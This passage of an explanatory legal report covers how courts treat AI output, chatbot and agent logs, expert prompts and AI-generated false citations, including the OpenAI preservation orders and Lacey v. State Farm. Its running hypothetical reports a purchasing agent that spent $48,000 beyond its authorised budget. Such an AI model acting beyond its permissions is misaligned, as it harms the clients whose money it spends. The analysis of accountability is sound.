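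US evidence rules have a gap when it comes to an AI model's own conclusions. The advisory committee thinks the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply to AI output because nobody can cross-examine an AI system. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, observes that no current rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit. Unlike the committee, he proposes extending the definition of hearsay to cover AI statements, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026). Judges could then use the existing exceptions to decide which AI statements to admit.

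### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 requires the party calling an expert to show that it is more likely than not that the testimony will help the jury or judge, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable methods, and applies those methods reliably to the case. Testimony from an expert who relies on AI already has to meet this test. In May 2025, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) recommended publishing a proposed Rule 707 for AI output that no expert presents.

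The 2025 text applied to "machine-generated evidence" that a party offered without an expert and that Rule 702 would have governed if a witness had given it. A court could admit such evidence only if it met Rule 702's four requirements. The text exempted the output of simple scientific instruments.

The proposal drew testimony at two hearings and more than 70 written comments. Many people thought "machine-generated" was too broad, even with the exemption. AAJ (2026), an association of American trial lawyers, objected that the committee's examples included a mercury thermometer, which is not a machine-generated source and has little in common with a Google Maps search. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) argues that the text would probably encourage parties to bring unreliable evidence to trial. A submission in the January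 hearing papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules called for standards designed for machines rather than borrowed from the rule for human experts.

People also disagreed about whether to act yet. Some saw no problem to solve, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

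On 7 May 2026, the committee discussed a redraft that replaces "machine-generated evidence" with "a product of artificial intelligence" and writes out the four requirements instead of referring to Rule 702. The redraft also drops the exemption for simple instruments. The party offering the output would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances, other proof could be enough, such as convincing validation tests that showed a low error rate. The party would have to give reasonable notice, and the rule would not apply to facts that a court can accept without proof.

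Under a draft note to judges, they should usually examine several things, including what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. A party relying on an agent's analysis would therefore benefit from keeping the model version, input and settings. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, judges should exclude the output in most cases under the note, though an expert could still overcome the problem with evidence about the system's training and error rate.

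The committee decided not to send the redraft out for comment before consulting technology experts. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that month that any version was more than three years from taking effect. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes the October 2026 symposium, which brought neither rule into force, as a chance to decide whether Rules 707 and 901(c) were necessary. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project, amid concerns about burdens on litigators and how to define AI. Officials have not yet decided to abandon it, but a firm designing its logs today should plan for the existing rules.

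Most event logs would fall outside Rule 707 even if the judiciary adopted it. A clerk who testified that a message went out at 14:16 would be stating a fact, not an expert opinion, so Rule 702 would not apply to the testimony and Rule 707 would not apply to a log entry recording the same fact. Ordinary logging software also falls outside the redraft's definition of AI because it makes no predictions, recommendations or decisions. A mail server's entry does not become an AI conclusion just because an AI agent sent the message.

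The consultancy would face a harder test if it asked a model to analyse the market and offered the answer to prove that no laboratory would have done the work for $40,000. A human witness would need expertise to give that opinion, so the rule would apply to the model's answer. The client could still offer the agent's statement that $48,000 was "within budget" as evidence of the mistake, without proving the agent reliable.

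A single log entry can contain both kinds of material. In Sharif's £500 example, the approval record gives the time of the decision, a confidence score of 0.97 and a risk score of 0.12. The time records an ordinary event, but the risk score is an AI assessment. If the payment company offered that score to prove that the payment was low-risk, it might need an expert. It could avoid needing one by using the score only to show what information its payment software had when it released the money.

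## ChatGPT logs and expert prompts: what must be kept and handed over

A party can offer an agent's log at trial only if someone has kept it. The other side usually gets a copy through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant material. US federal judges have so far applied the discovery rules mainly to chatbots, and the largest dispute concerns ChatGPT. The New York Times and other plaintiffs sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement and wanted to see what ChatGPT had written for its users.

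### The order to keep deleted chats

When a user deleted a ChatGPT conversation, OpenAI normally erased it from its systems within 30 days. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang of the Southern District of New York ordered the company to "preserve and segregate" output logs it would otherwise have deleted. According to Subject to Inquiry, a blog by the law firm McGuireWoods, Wang had learned that OpenAI had been deleting a significant volume of logs. The deletions seem to have followed the company's usual policy.

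The order covered conversations that users had asked OpenAI to delete, and any that privacy laws might require it to delete. OpenAI had used both reasons to justify its deletions. It asked Wang to reconsider, but Wang refused within days. *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* explains that Wang thought it too early to weigh the burden on OpenAI or to decide whether deletions would bias a later sample. If people who used ChatGPT to read paywalled articles deleted their chats more often than others did, the remaining logs would understate the copying.

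OpenAI had to preserve newly deleted logs for about four and a half months, until 26 September 2025. The parties negotiated that end date, and Wang approved their agreement on 9 October. OpenAI still had to hold the logs it had already set aside and keep preserving data from accounts listed in an appendix. To comply with local privacy law, the agreement excluded requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

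Wang stopped the deletions and left the argument about scope for later. This was hard on users who thought their chats were gone, but a preservation order, unlike a deletion, can be reversed. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to build systems that can pause deletion for one user, region or product. A consultancy with such a system could keep one client's traces without having to keep everyone else's.

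### Twenty million conversations

The publishers first asked for 1.4 billion logs, according to the law firm Anderson Kill. They wanted to measure how often ChatGPT's text infringed their copyright, nearly copied their articles or substituted for them. *When Chats Become Evidence* (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2026) reports that OpenAI keeps tens of billions of such logs. OpenAI objected that the request was burdensome and raised privacy concerns, and it proposed to run searches itself instead of handing over the raw data.

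Wang ordered OpenAI to produce a sample of 20 million logs with users' identifying details removed. K&L Gates' *Is AI Generated Content Discoverable* (2026) summarises a ruling of 2 December 2025, which found that the logs were relevant to whether ChatGPT reproduced copyrighted works. It also found that anonymisation and a protective order restricting who may see the logs could reduce the harm to privacy. The district court upheld Wang's orders on 5 January 2026.

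Anonymisation does not fully protect users' privacy. A person who asks a chatbot about an illness or a quarrel at work can be recognisable without a name, and Anderson Kill notes that it is unclear how thoroughly OpenAI removed personal information. The restrictions on access to the logs therefore matter as much as the anonymisation.

Sampling works when the question is how often something happened. In December 2026, another New York judge gave the AI music company Udio until the 18th to hand Sony Music a sample of its prompt and output logs. Bot Mutiny's *Udio Must Give Sony a Sample of Its Prompt Logs* (2026) reports that the two companies had hired a neutral statistician to help choose the sample. The client in the consultancy's dispute needs the complete trace of one purchase, including the name of the person who approved it, so neither sampling nor anonymisation would help.

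### Why the Times did not have to produce its own logs

OpenAI and Microsoft also asked the New York Times for every prompt and output from ChatExplorer, an internal tool its staff used that connected to OpenAI's models. They wanted four hours of testimony about how the newspaper had preserved those logs as well. Wang refused both requests on 19 September 2025.

Arnold & Porter's *Courts Are Starting To Define What "AI Discovery" Means* (2025) reports that the logs were not relevant to the main copyright issues and that reviewing them would have been disproportionate even if they had been. The Times had objected to reviewing about 80,000 entries, a figure given in Mondaq's *Is AI Generated Content Discoverable*. Lawyers would have had to check them for confidential legal advice before handing them over.

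Both rulings apply the same federal rule, which lets a party obtain unprivileged material that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case. Judges consider the amount at stake, how important the material is, which side has access to it, and whether the burden outweighs the likely benefit. The number of logs alone does not decide the matter. OpenAI had to produce 20 million logs, which could contain the copying itself, while the Times did not have to produce 80,000 logs that showed how its own staff used a tool.

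The trace of the $48,000 purchase resembles OpenAI's logs because it records the act that caused the loss. The consultancy's traces for other clients are more like ChatExplorer's. The client could still ask for some of them if it claimed that the consultancy knew its agent had overspent before. A judge might then allow a search of those traces for purchases above the limit.

A firm's rules for using AI are easier to obtain than its logs because they are short and cost little to review. In June 2026, a magistrate judge in New York ordered publishers suing the AI company Cohere to hand over their policies on AI in the newsroom, according to Law360's *News Orgs Must Give Cohere AI Use Policies*. The consultancy should expect to produce any document that sets out what its staff may let agents buy.

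### When the vendor has the only copy

Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a party request documents and electronic data in the other side's "possession, custody, or control". A party can have control of data stored on another company's computers. Some courts require a legal right to obtain the data, while others accept a practical ability to get it.

If the consultancy's contract lets it export its traces, it probably controls them under both the legal-right and practical-ability tests. If the contract doesn't mention export but an administrator can download the traces, the consultancy has the practical ability to obtain them but may not have the legal right. If it has neither, the client may have to subpoena the vendor, as Robert Peck did when his doctor could not obtain her own audit material.

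Subject to Inquiry points out that OpenAI built and owned the system whose logs it had to keep. Courts might find that a company that merely licenses an AI tool does not control the tool's data. That argument is reasonable for the vendor's internal diagnostics but much weaker for conversations the company can open on its own screen.

### What happens when a 30-day log disappears

The duty to preserve evidence begins when a party reasonably expects a lawsuit, which can be long before anyone files one. If the party then loses electronic information, Rule 37(e) lets a federal court respond only if the party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve the information and it can't be restored or replaced.

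If the loss harms the other side, the court can order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice", such as letting that side tell the jury about the missing records. The most severe sanctions require a finding that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the information, not just that it was grossly careless. With that finding, the court can dismiss a claim, enter judgment by default or instruct the jury to presume that the information was unfavourable.

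The consultancy's $8,000 dispute is too small for a federal court, which generally hears contract claims between citizens of different states only if they exceed $75,000. But many states have similar rules, and the sums are larger when an agent makes purchases all year. Suppose the agent accepted the quote on 1 March and the vendor deletes each trace after 30 days, so the trace of this purchase would be deleted on 31 March.

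| Client first complains | What the consultancy does | Likely result under Rule 37(e) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April | Finds that the vendor has deleted the trace | No sanction, if it had no earlier reason to expect a claim |
| 20 March | Exports the trace that week | No loss |
| 20 March | Forgets about the deletion setting | Measures to cure the harm to the client |
| 20 March | Lets the deletion run in order to destroy the trace | Possibly a presumption against it, or judgment for the client |

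In the first case, the consultancy might avoid a sanction and still lose the dispute, because it no longer has evidence of what its partner saw at 14:31. The laboratory could replace a lost copy of the acceptance email, but probably nothing could replace a lost approval screen.

Some vendors offer zero data retention, meaning they store no prompts or outputs after processing a request. Rule 37(e) covers information that a party should have preserved but lost, so it is a poor fit for a trace that never existed. However, K&L Gates' *Preserving AI-Generated ESI in Anticipation of Litigation* (2026) advises companies to enable logging where necessary once they expect a lawsuit. If the consultancy kept running the same agent on the same project after the client complained, and left logging off, it would have to explain why it let new evidence disappear.

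### Putting an agent's records on hold

A legal hold is an instruction to stop deleting material that may matter to a lawsuit. Companies traditionally send one to the employees involved, telling them to keep their emails. K&L Gates warns that this may fail for AI tools, because the vendor's software can keep deleting or overwriting records even if every employee complies.

The Times made a related mistake with ChatExplorer. Kilpatrick's *Discoverability of Generative AI Prompts and Outputs* recounts that the newspaper's in-house lawyers ordered a hold, but the employee responsible believed the logs were already under a one-year retention policy. They were in a storage area that kept them for only 90 days. After discovering the error, the Times moved the logs to an area with a 360-day limit and began writing the data to separate storage with a ten-year limit.

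Wang did not have to decide whether the newspaper had taken reasonable steps, because the lost logs were irrelevant. The consultancy could not rely on that reasoning if it made the same mistake with the trace of the disputed purchase, because that trace would be relevant.

Kilpatrick recommends that a hold notice name the AI tools it covers and require people to preserve prompts, outputs, logs and metadata, along with documents that describe or summarise them. The notice should also identify every place where these might be stored. For an agent, it needs to cover approval events, the permissions in force and the software configuration, which the agent's vendor may store separately from the conversation. Someone should open the saved trace and check that it is complete. Exporting the trace early is safer than relying on a promise that automatic deletion has stopped.

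### The case for keeping less

Logs are cheap to store but expensive for lawyers to review. At two minutes an entry, reviewing the Times's 80,000 entries would take about 2,700 hours. Traces also contain personal information, other clients' documents and whatever employees ask a workplace tool for their own purposes. A full trace can also help an opponent, for example by including a colleague's remark that nobody checks the agent's work.

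K&L Gates recommends deciding how long to keep an AI record based on its content and business purpose. A company might then discard exploratory prompts and drafts that did not inform any decision. This is sensible advice for conversations, but it gives much less support for deleting an agent's log of a purchase or filing, since an agent that acts has usually gone beyond exploration.

These arguments justify a short retention period that a firm adopts in advance and applies to everyone, unless another rule requires a longer one, as auditors' rules do. But once a claim is likely, a party must suspend its routine deletion policy, as the court held in *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* (2003), a leading New York decision that Kilpatrick quotes. Wang ordered OpenAI to stop applying its deletion policy to the logs even though the policy was routine. A firm that cut its retention period from a year to 30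 days just after its agent overspent would give its client evidence of intent.

A short retention period also gives the firm little time to recognise a dispute. If the firm deletes traces after 30 days and an employee takes five weeks to tell the lawyers about an angry phone call, the trace will already be gone. A firm that keeps traces only briefly therefore needs staff to report complaints promptly.

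On 3 December 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for federal prosecutors assessing compliance at companies that develop or use AI. According to Robinson (2026), prosecutors should consider whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what people instructed and what the system did. One suggested question is whether independent staff can reconstruct an agent's actions across different systems and outside companies. Under the guidance, prosecutors should also examine whether choosing zero data retention is reasonable given the risks.

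Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that the memo "creates no new legal obligations" and requires no particular recordkeeping procedure. It also does not govern private lawsuits. But a firm that chose zero retention for good privacy reasons would do well to write those reasons down and keep its own log of what its agents did, which it can do even if its vendor stores nothing.

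### An expert witness's prompts

In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil*, an environmental group sued the operators of a fuel terminal in New Haven, Connecticut, alleging that they had failed to prepare it for severe weather and rising seas. The foundation hired Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science at Harvard, as an expert witness. Her research assistant, Alexander Kaurov, used OpenAI models on Microsoft's Azure cloud service to select documents from the thousands of pages that Shell and the other defendants had produced. Oreskes testified that she had used "AI as a sieve", and Shell asked for the prompts.

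Arnold & Porter's *Court Rules Expert's AI Prompts Are Fair Game Under Rule 26* (2026) describes the foundation's three arguments, all of which Magistrate Judge Thomas Farrish rejected on 18 May 2026. One was that prompts fell outside discovery altogether. Farrish replied that parties may investigate an expert's methods, and that narrowing the documents to a workable set was part of Oreskes's method. Another relied on an agreement between the parties that shielded experts' notes and drafts. Farrish held that such an agreement "must be quite clear" before it can block relevant evidence, and it was not clear that a prompt was a note.

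Finally, the foundation said that Oreskes had used only "search terms", which it had already handed over. Courts usually accept a party's word that nothing more exists, but Kaurov had referred to prompts in a sworn declaration, so Shell had good reason to doubt the foundation's claim. Farrish ordered the foundation to disclose any prompts or swear that none existed, and warned of sanctions if that statement proved false, according to the law firm Dechert.

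Minerva26's *When Your Expert Uses AI* (2026) explains that a list of search terms would not be enough because a language model also receives instructions. "Find every mention of sea-level rise" and "find evidence that managers ignored sea-level rise" contain the same search term but could select very different documents. Kaurov had also used the prompts interactively, so earlier results may have influenced later instructions. Oreskes's side replied that she reviewed every document the model selected and that AI wrote none of her report. Such a review makes the selected documents safer to rely on, but it does not show which documents the model left out.

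The district court paused the order on 3 June while it considered the foundation's objections. The foundation also objected that Shell had asked for the prompts by email and never served a formal request. In November, Judge Vernon Oliver overruled all the objections and gave the foundation until 18 December to comply. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports that he added a second reason, which was that prompts that determine which documents an expert reads are part of "the basis" for her opinions, and federal rules already require her report to disclose that basis.

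There may be little left to disclose, because Kaurov declared that he had not saved a complete log of the prompts and outputs. Minerva26 argues that the foundation must also ask Microsoft, because Kaurov was a Microsoft customer and Azure may store prompts for a time to detect abuse. If Microsoft kept nothing, the foundation could face a dispute under Rule 37(e) about why its team did not save the log.

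The ruling is narrower than some headlines suggest. The Initial Report's *When an Expert Team Used AI to Search Case Documents* (2026) notes that Farrish's order did not address lawyers' prompts, privilege or whether Oreskes could testify. The order still gives any accountant or engineer who testifies as an expert a strong reason to save prompts from the first day. The consultancy's partner, however, would be a witness to the disputed events. The instruction typed at 14:10 is ordinary evidence, much like an email to a junior colleague, and the client would not need to rely on *Conservation Law Foundation* to obtain it.

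### Prompts by clients and lawyers

Attorney-client privilege and the work-product doctrine can each keep a prompt out of discovery. The privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. The work-product doctrine covers material prepared for a lawsuit and gives the strongest protection to a lawyer's own opinions and strategy.

In *United States v. Heppner*, a criminal case in New York, the defendant had used an AI tool to create documents that he later sent to his lawyers. In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff held that the documents were not work product, because the lawyers had not asked for them and they did not reflect the lawyers' strategy. He also held that they were not privileged, because the defendant had disclosed the information to a third party through a tool whose terms said that submissions were not confidential. Inside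 Class Actions, a blog by the law firm Covington, suggests that a business tool with confidentiality terms might have led to a different result.

In *Warner v. Gilbarco* and *Morgan v. V2X*, two other federal courts protected AI material created by people representing themselves in civil suits. According to Minerva26, the courts treated AI platforms as tools and held that using one did not waive work-product protection. Work product normally loses its protection when it reaches an opponent, whereas sharing a privileged communication with almost any outsider can end the privilege. This difference helps reconcile the two decisions with the one in Heppner's case, as does the fact that people who represent themselves do the work a lawyer would otherwise do, while Heppner had lawyers and acted without them.

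Lawyers' prompts receive more protection. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), lawyers preparing a copyright claim had questioned ChatGPT to test their theories. The federal court in Northern California held that their prompts revealed "counsel's mental impressions and opinions" and were therefore opinion work product, which an opponent can almost never obtain. OpenAI had argued that the prompts were factual material, which a party can obtain if it has a substantial need and no reasonable alternative.

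Another judge in that district followed *Tremblay* in *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, but a later ruling in the case shows how lawyers can lose the protection. Music publishers had investigated Anthropic's model, Claude, and indicated that investigators and client witnesses would testify about the investigation. In December 2025, the court held that by doing so, they had waived protection for the prompts and outputs from after the lawsuit began. It did not order them to produce earlier ones, because Anthropic could cross-examine witnesses using the investigation's statistics without seeing the lawyers' thinking.

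A New York state court applied a similar principle in *T.B. v. Big Brothers Big Sisters* (2025). A lawyer had disclosed part of a ChatGPT transcript, and the court ordered production of the rest. Involving a lawyer also does not guarantee privilege. In the OpenAI litigation, a court refused to protect a spreadsheet of employees' prompts, supposedly made at an in-house lawyer's direction, because it contained no legal advice and no entries by a lawyer.

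The consultancy's partner should therefore be careful about questioning an AI after the invoice arrives. Asking a public chatbot whether the click at 14:31 counts as approval might create a document that the client can obtain. So might asking the purchasing agent why it accepted the quote, as PocketOS's founder did after the deletion. If the consultancy's lawyer designs the questions, *Tremblay* may protect them, but the original trace remains ordinary business material no matter who later studies it.

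### A ruling on an agent that opened files

These disputes mostly concern text that people exchanged with a model. But *Airbnb v. Tillman*, which a federal magistrate judge in Kansas decided on 2 December 2026, concerns an agent with access to a folder. Alan Tillman, who was defending himself in a trademark case, kept Airbnb's confidential documents in a folder on his own computer. He let a project in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, open that folder when it worked on the case.

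The protective order required a party to certify in writing, before submitting confidential material to an AI tool, that the material would be deleted at the end of the case, protected from unauthorised access and kept in a secure environment. Tillman gave no certificate and argued that he had not uploaded anything. Judge Jennifer Wieland held that giving the agent access to the files amounted to submitting them. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) reports that Wieland barred Tillman from using AI on Airbnb's confidential material and ordered him to pay Airbnb's reasonable expenses for the sanctions motion. The judge refused to ban AI from the whole case or to strike his filings.

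Tillman admitted that the program had reviewed an expert report, so Airbnb did not need the agent's log to prove it. A log could have shown which other files the agent opened and what it sent to OpenAI. Tillman also said he could delete his own folder but could not "independently certify" what the provider kept in its backups.

The case does not decide when a party must hand over the trace of an agent that acted for it, and a clear 2026 ruling on this is hard to find. The ordinary rules suggest what a judge might do. The record of a tool call that sent an email or spent money is direct evidence of what happened, and the recipient already knows part of it. If a lawyer directed the agent, the instructions in the same trace might reveal legal strategy. A judge could order the lawyer to produce the record of the actions with the strategy blacked out, which is easier when the software stores instructions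 and tool calls as separate entries.

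## False citations in court filings: tracing who delegated and who checked

Lawyers delegated research and drafting long before AI agents, and their professional rules make them answer for the result. Since 2023, courts have applied those rules to false citations generated by AI, which refer to judgments that do not exist or do not contain what the lawyer attributes to them. Most of the tools were chatbots or research assistants rather than agents, but judges still had to find out who delegated the work, who knew which tool had produced it, and who checked it, much as the consultancy's client would with the $48,000 purchase.

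### What the rules require lawyers to do and to record

The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes Model Rules that become binding when a state adopts them, often with changes. Five of these rules govern most delegated work.

| Model Rule | What the lawyer must do | What the lawyer must record |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1, competence | Bring the skill, thoroughness and preparation the work reasonably needs | Nothing specified |
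| 1.4, communication | Consult the client about methods and explain enough for informed decisions | Nothing specified |
| 1.5, fees | Charge no unreasonable fee | A signed agreement for contingency fees; other terms preferably in writing |
| 5.1, supervising lawyers | Make reasonable efforts to ensure that the firm's other lawyers follow the rules | Nothing specified |
| 5.3, non-lawyer help | Make the same efforts for paralegals and outside services | Nothing specified |

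Under Rules 5.1 and 5.3, a supervisor can also be responsible for someone else's breach if the supervisor ordered the conduct, knowingly ratified it, or learned of it in time to limit the harm and took no reasonable action. A disciplinary body therefore needs evidence of what the supervisor knew and when, though neither rule requires anyone to create that evidence.

Rule 1.15 of the Model Rules requires lawyers to keep complete records of client funds and property, and suggests keeping them for five years after the work ends. The Model Rules have no comparable requirement to record who checked a brief.

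The ABA's Formal Opinion 512, published in July 2024, applied the rules to generative AI. Competence requires lawyers to have a reasonable understanding of the tool and to check its output as much as the tool and task require. If a lawyer has tested a tool on a sample of contracts and found its summaries accurate, the lawyer may not need to reread every contract in the set. A lawyer who relies on this should keep a record of the test, because without it the decision not to reread looks careless.

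The client is entitled to know that AI was used if they ask, or if its output will influence a significant decision in the case. A lawyer who bills by the hour and spends 15 minutes entering information into an AI tool may charge for those minutes and for reviewing the draft, but not for the hours the tool saved. Managers must set clear policies and train their staff. The opinion doesn't list the records that would prove compliance, though honest time entries would prove some of it.

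### State guidance on agents

State bars have begun to address agents directly. The State Bar of California's *Generative AI Practical Guidance* tells lawyers not to let an agent give legal advice or prepare and file pleadings without "meaningful lawyer supervision" and review. It replaced 2023 guidance, according to Wilson Elser's *California State Bar Issues 2026 Ethics Guidance on AI Use*. Morris (2026), in *Supplemental COPRAC AI Public Comment*, explains that lawyers must understand how autonomous the system is, when it may act, which data it can reach and what safeguards it has. These settings change, so without a dated copy of them, a lawyer would struggle to prove that understanding a year later.

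California's guidance bases the duty to supervise an agent on competence, while Oregon's starts from Rule 5.3. The Oregon State Bar's *Formal Opinion No 2026-208* (2026) covers agents that take on new clients and, once given a goal, can create further agents without human input. NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026) explains that the lawyer's duty is to supervise the company providing the service, and that the agent does not count as an "assistant". A lawyer in Oregon would therefore want the vendor's contract and test results on file, as well as the agent's traces.

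The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use* applies lawyers' existing duties to AI, including agents, and identifies no new ones, according to National Law Review's *Alabama State Bar Issues AI Ethics Guidance for Lawyers* (2026).

California may go further by changing its binding rules. In March 2026, a State Bar committee approved proposed amendments to six rules (Butler, 2026, *California State Bar's proposed AI ethics rules put attorneys on notice*). The state's Supreme Court had specifically asked the committee to address agents, but the draft never uses the term "agentic AI", according to the Daily Journal's *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI*. Morris prefers amending existing rules to writing a separate AI rule, because definitions of particular technologies soon go out of date. That is a good argument for a durable duty to supervise,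 but it doesn't explain why there should be no duty to keep records, which could be just as durable.

### *Lacey v. State Farm*: an outline that passed between firms

Jackie Lacey sued her insurer, State Farm, and the two law firms representing her filed a brief that contained false citations. The federal trial court for the Los Angeles area published its sanctions order with the lawyers' sworn declarations attached, which together provide evidence of how the citations entered the brief (C.D. Cal. 2025). Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, wrote the order as special master, a person the court appoints to handle part of a case.

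On 9 April 2025, Trent Copeland, a partner at Ellis George, emailed an outline of the brief to a partner and an associate at K&L Gates. He had prepared it partly with CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision and Google Gemini, but did not tell them. The associate used the outline in his draft. Copeland's firm took over the final version and filed it at about noon on 14 April.

Wilner looked up several of the cases on Westlaw, a legal database. He could not find one of them, and a long quotation from another did not appear in the judgment. He emailed the lawyers at about 4 pm. Two hours later he received a revised version without those two errors, with an email saying that the references had been "inadvertently included". At least half a dozen other AI errors remained. In all, about nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases did not exist.

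The next day Wilner ordered the lawyers to explain under oath how the two errors had got into the brief, which lawyers and staff were responsible, and whether anyone had used AI. He also required one of the two partners to check every citation personally, and gave the lawyers three days to comply.

According to the declarations, each lawyer had relied on somebody else to check citations. Copeland assumed that the people drafting the brief would do it. The K&L Gates partner presumed, without asking, that Ellis George would do it before filing. The associate checked the cases he found himself but believed the ones in the outline had already been checked. K&L Gates blocked its lawyers from using such AI tools without specific training, and the false citations reached the firm in an ordinary email from a trusted colleague, so its own software logs would probably have shown no AI use.

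Wilner also obtained the outline, which showed where the errors had entered the brief but not which of the three tools had produced them. Copeland could not tell whether a tool had returned false information or he had copied it wrongly. Saved sessions from the tools could have shown which had happened, but Wilner's order of 15 April did not ask for prompts. The published papers also differ on who submitted the last version. Wilner attributes it to K&L Gates, while that firm's partner swore that Copeland filed it; the upload record would have shown who did.

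None of these gaps affected the outcome. Wilner found that the lawyers had collectively acted in a way "tantamount to bad faith" because they had used AI without disclosing it, failed to check its output and, above all, resubmitted a defective brief without an adequate explanation. He struck the briefs and refused the documents Lacey had sought. He ordered the firms to pay a combined $31,100, with $26,100 for his own fees and $5,000 towards State Farm's. He imposed no penalty on any individual, partly because their declarations had been candid.

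K&L Gates had argued that it neither signed the brief nor knew about the AI, but Wilner made both firms liable for the whole sum. If one firm later wanted the other to pay more, the details Wilner had not needed would matter. A line in Copeland's email identifying the AI research might have prevented the problem, and would have shown exactly what K&L Gates knew. In the consultancy's case, the handoff message between the two agents would serve the same purpose.

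### The notes that cleared a paralegal

In the High Court case *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), a barrister cited five non-existent cases in a homelessness claim. When the council's solicitor asked about them, the law centre that had instructed the barrister sent a dismissive email about "cosmetic errors". A paralegal's name was on the email. A judge ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay £2,000 each, and the matter went to a higher panel.

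Before the hearing, Dame Victoria Sharp, the panel's senior judge, identified the lawyers and organisations involved. Her order, *Alharoun v Qatar National Bank* (Sharp, 2025), which covered *Ayinde* and a second case, let them file written evidence but did not specify what it should contain. By the hearing the client had waived legal privilege, so the panel could read the law centre's internal emails and its attendance notes (a lawyer's notes of calls and meetings). These showed that the barrister had drafted the email and that the paralegal's supervising solicitor had approved it. The panel concluded that the paralegal was "not at fault in any way" and referred the solicitor to his regulator.

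The barrister said the false cases came from a digital list she kept. She had deleted the list on 22 April 2025, after the first hearing, on the advice of a senior colleague. She denied using AI tools for research, though she accepted that she might have relied on AI summaries in search results without realising what they were. The judges thought that either she had knowingly cited false cases, or she had used AI and her denial was untrue. They decided against contempt proceedings, partly because such proceedings could not easily resolve the disputed facts, and asked her regulator to consider how she came to delete the list and whether anyone could recover it. The list might have contained her sources, and its metadata might have shown when each entry was added.

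In the second case, *Al-Haroun*, a solicitor relied on legal research that his client had done with AI. Of 45 citations, 18 were to cases that did not exist. A barrister had seen the documents and advised against making the application, but nobody had taken an attendance note. The lawyers disagreed about exactly what he had advised, and without a note neither could prove that he had given a warning. The panel did not refer the barrister to his regulator.

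### Nobody had read the cases

The Ninth Circuit's *LNU v. Blanche* (2026) concerned an immigration firm that employed unlicensed law graduates to write its legal arguments. Mike Singh Sethi signed briefs containing two non-existent cases, false quotations and misdescribed judgments. He later called the non-existent cases typographical errors. His colleague William Rounds told the judges three times at the hearing that the firm had not used AI, then conceded that AI use was "possible". Rounds also admitted that no licensed lawyer had read the cases the brief writer cited.

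The lawyers eventually accepted that a brief writer had probably used AI against the firm's policy. The court considered the policy irrelevant and noted that the lawyers had not supplied a written copy. In its view, a lawyer who signs and files a false citation breaks the rules, whatever the citation's source. By signing, the lawyer attests to having reviewed the filing and takes responsibility for its accuracy, and so must read the authorities it cites.

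The source of the error mattered once the lawyers had to explain it. The judges held that a lawyer who discovers such an error must tell the court and the other side immediately, describe the kind of error, and disclose how it happened. A firm that doesn't know which tools its drafters used can't fully comply. The court fined Sethi and Rounds $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months, mainly for their lack of candour.

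For two years, every lawyer at the firm must also attach a sworn statement to each filing. The signer must state whether anyone used generative AI, name the tool, and certify that they personally reviewed the filing and that all citations and quotations refer to existing authority. The signer does not expressly have to certify that the cited cases support the argument, although the judges thought a real case cited for something it does not support might be more dangerous in the long run than a made-up one, because the error is harder to notice. They cited 2024 tests in which two specialist legal tools gave false or unsupported answers to 17% and 33% of questions, but acknowledged that newer tools might do better.

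### What the judges asked for

The Fifth Circuit (2026) also required a lawyer to explain unsupported quotations and citations in a reply brief. From her responses, the judges concluded in February that AI had drafted "a substantial portion, if not all" of the brief, that she had not verified the result, and that she had not been forthcoming. They fined her $2,500.

| Case | Account the court requested | Most useful evidence | What remained unclear |
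|---|---|---|---|
| *Lacey* | Sworn statements on who was responsible and whether they used AI; a check of every citation | The AI outline and three versions of the brief | Which tool produced which error |
| *Ayinde* | Any written evidence the lawyers chose to file | Internal emails and attendance notes | Where the five cases came from |
| *Al-Haroun* | The same | A schedule of 45 citations by court staff | What the barrister had advised |
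| *LNU* | Reasons not to impose discipline | Answers at the hearing and sworn declarations | Which tool the brief writer used |
| Fifth Circuit | A response to a show-cause order | The lawyer's own responses | How much of the brief AI wrote |

Some judges now ask lawyers to disclose their use of AI before any problem has arisen. Law360's *Judges' AI Orders Keep Trickling In As Fake Citations Persist* describes a 2025 policy of Magistrate Judge José Arteaga in Pennsylvania that requires lawyers to identify the AI-generated parts of a document, name the tools, and certify that they have checked every citation. To comply, a firm has to track which passages came from a tool as its staff draft.

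Neither Wilner's order nor Sharp's asked specifically for prompts or time entries. That makes sense in a disciplinary matter, since a citation to a non-existent case is false whatever the prompt was, and a prompt may reveal a lawyer's protected legal strategy. Both records could matter more in a negligence claim. If Lacey sued her lawyers for losing the chance to obtain State Farm's documents, she could use their time entries to show that nobody had spent time checking the citations. The firms might use the prompts to show whether a tool's supplier shared the blame.

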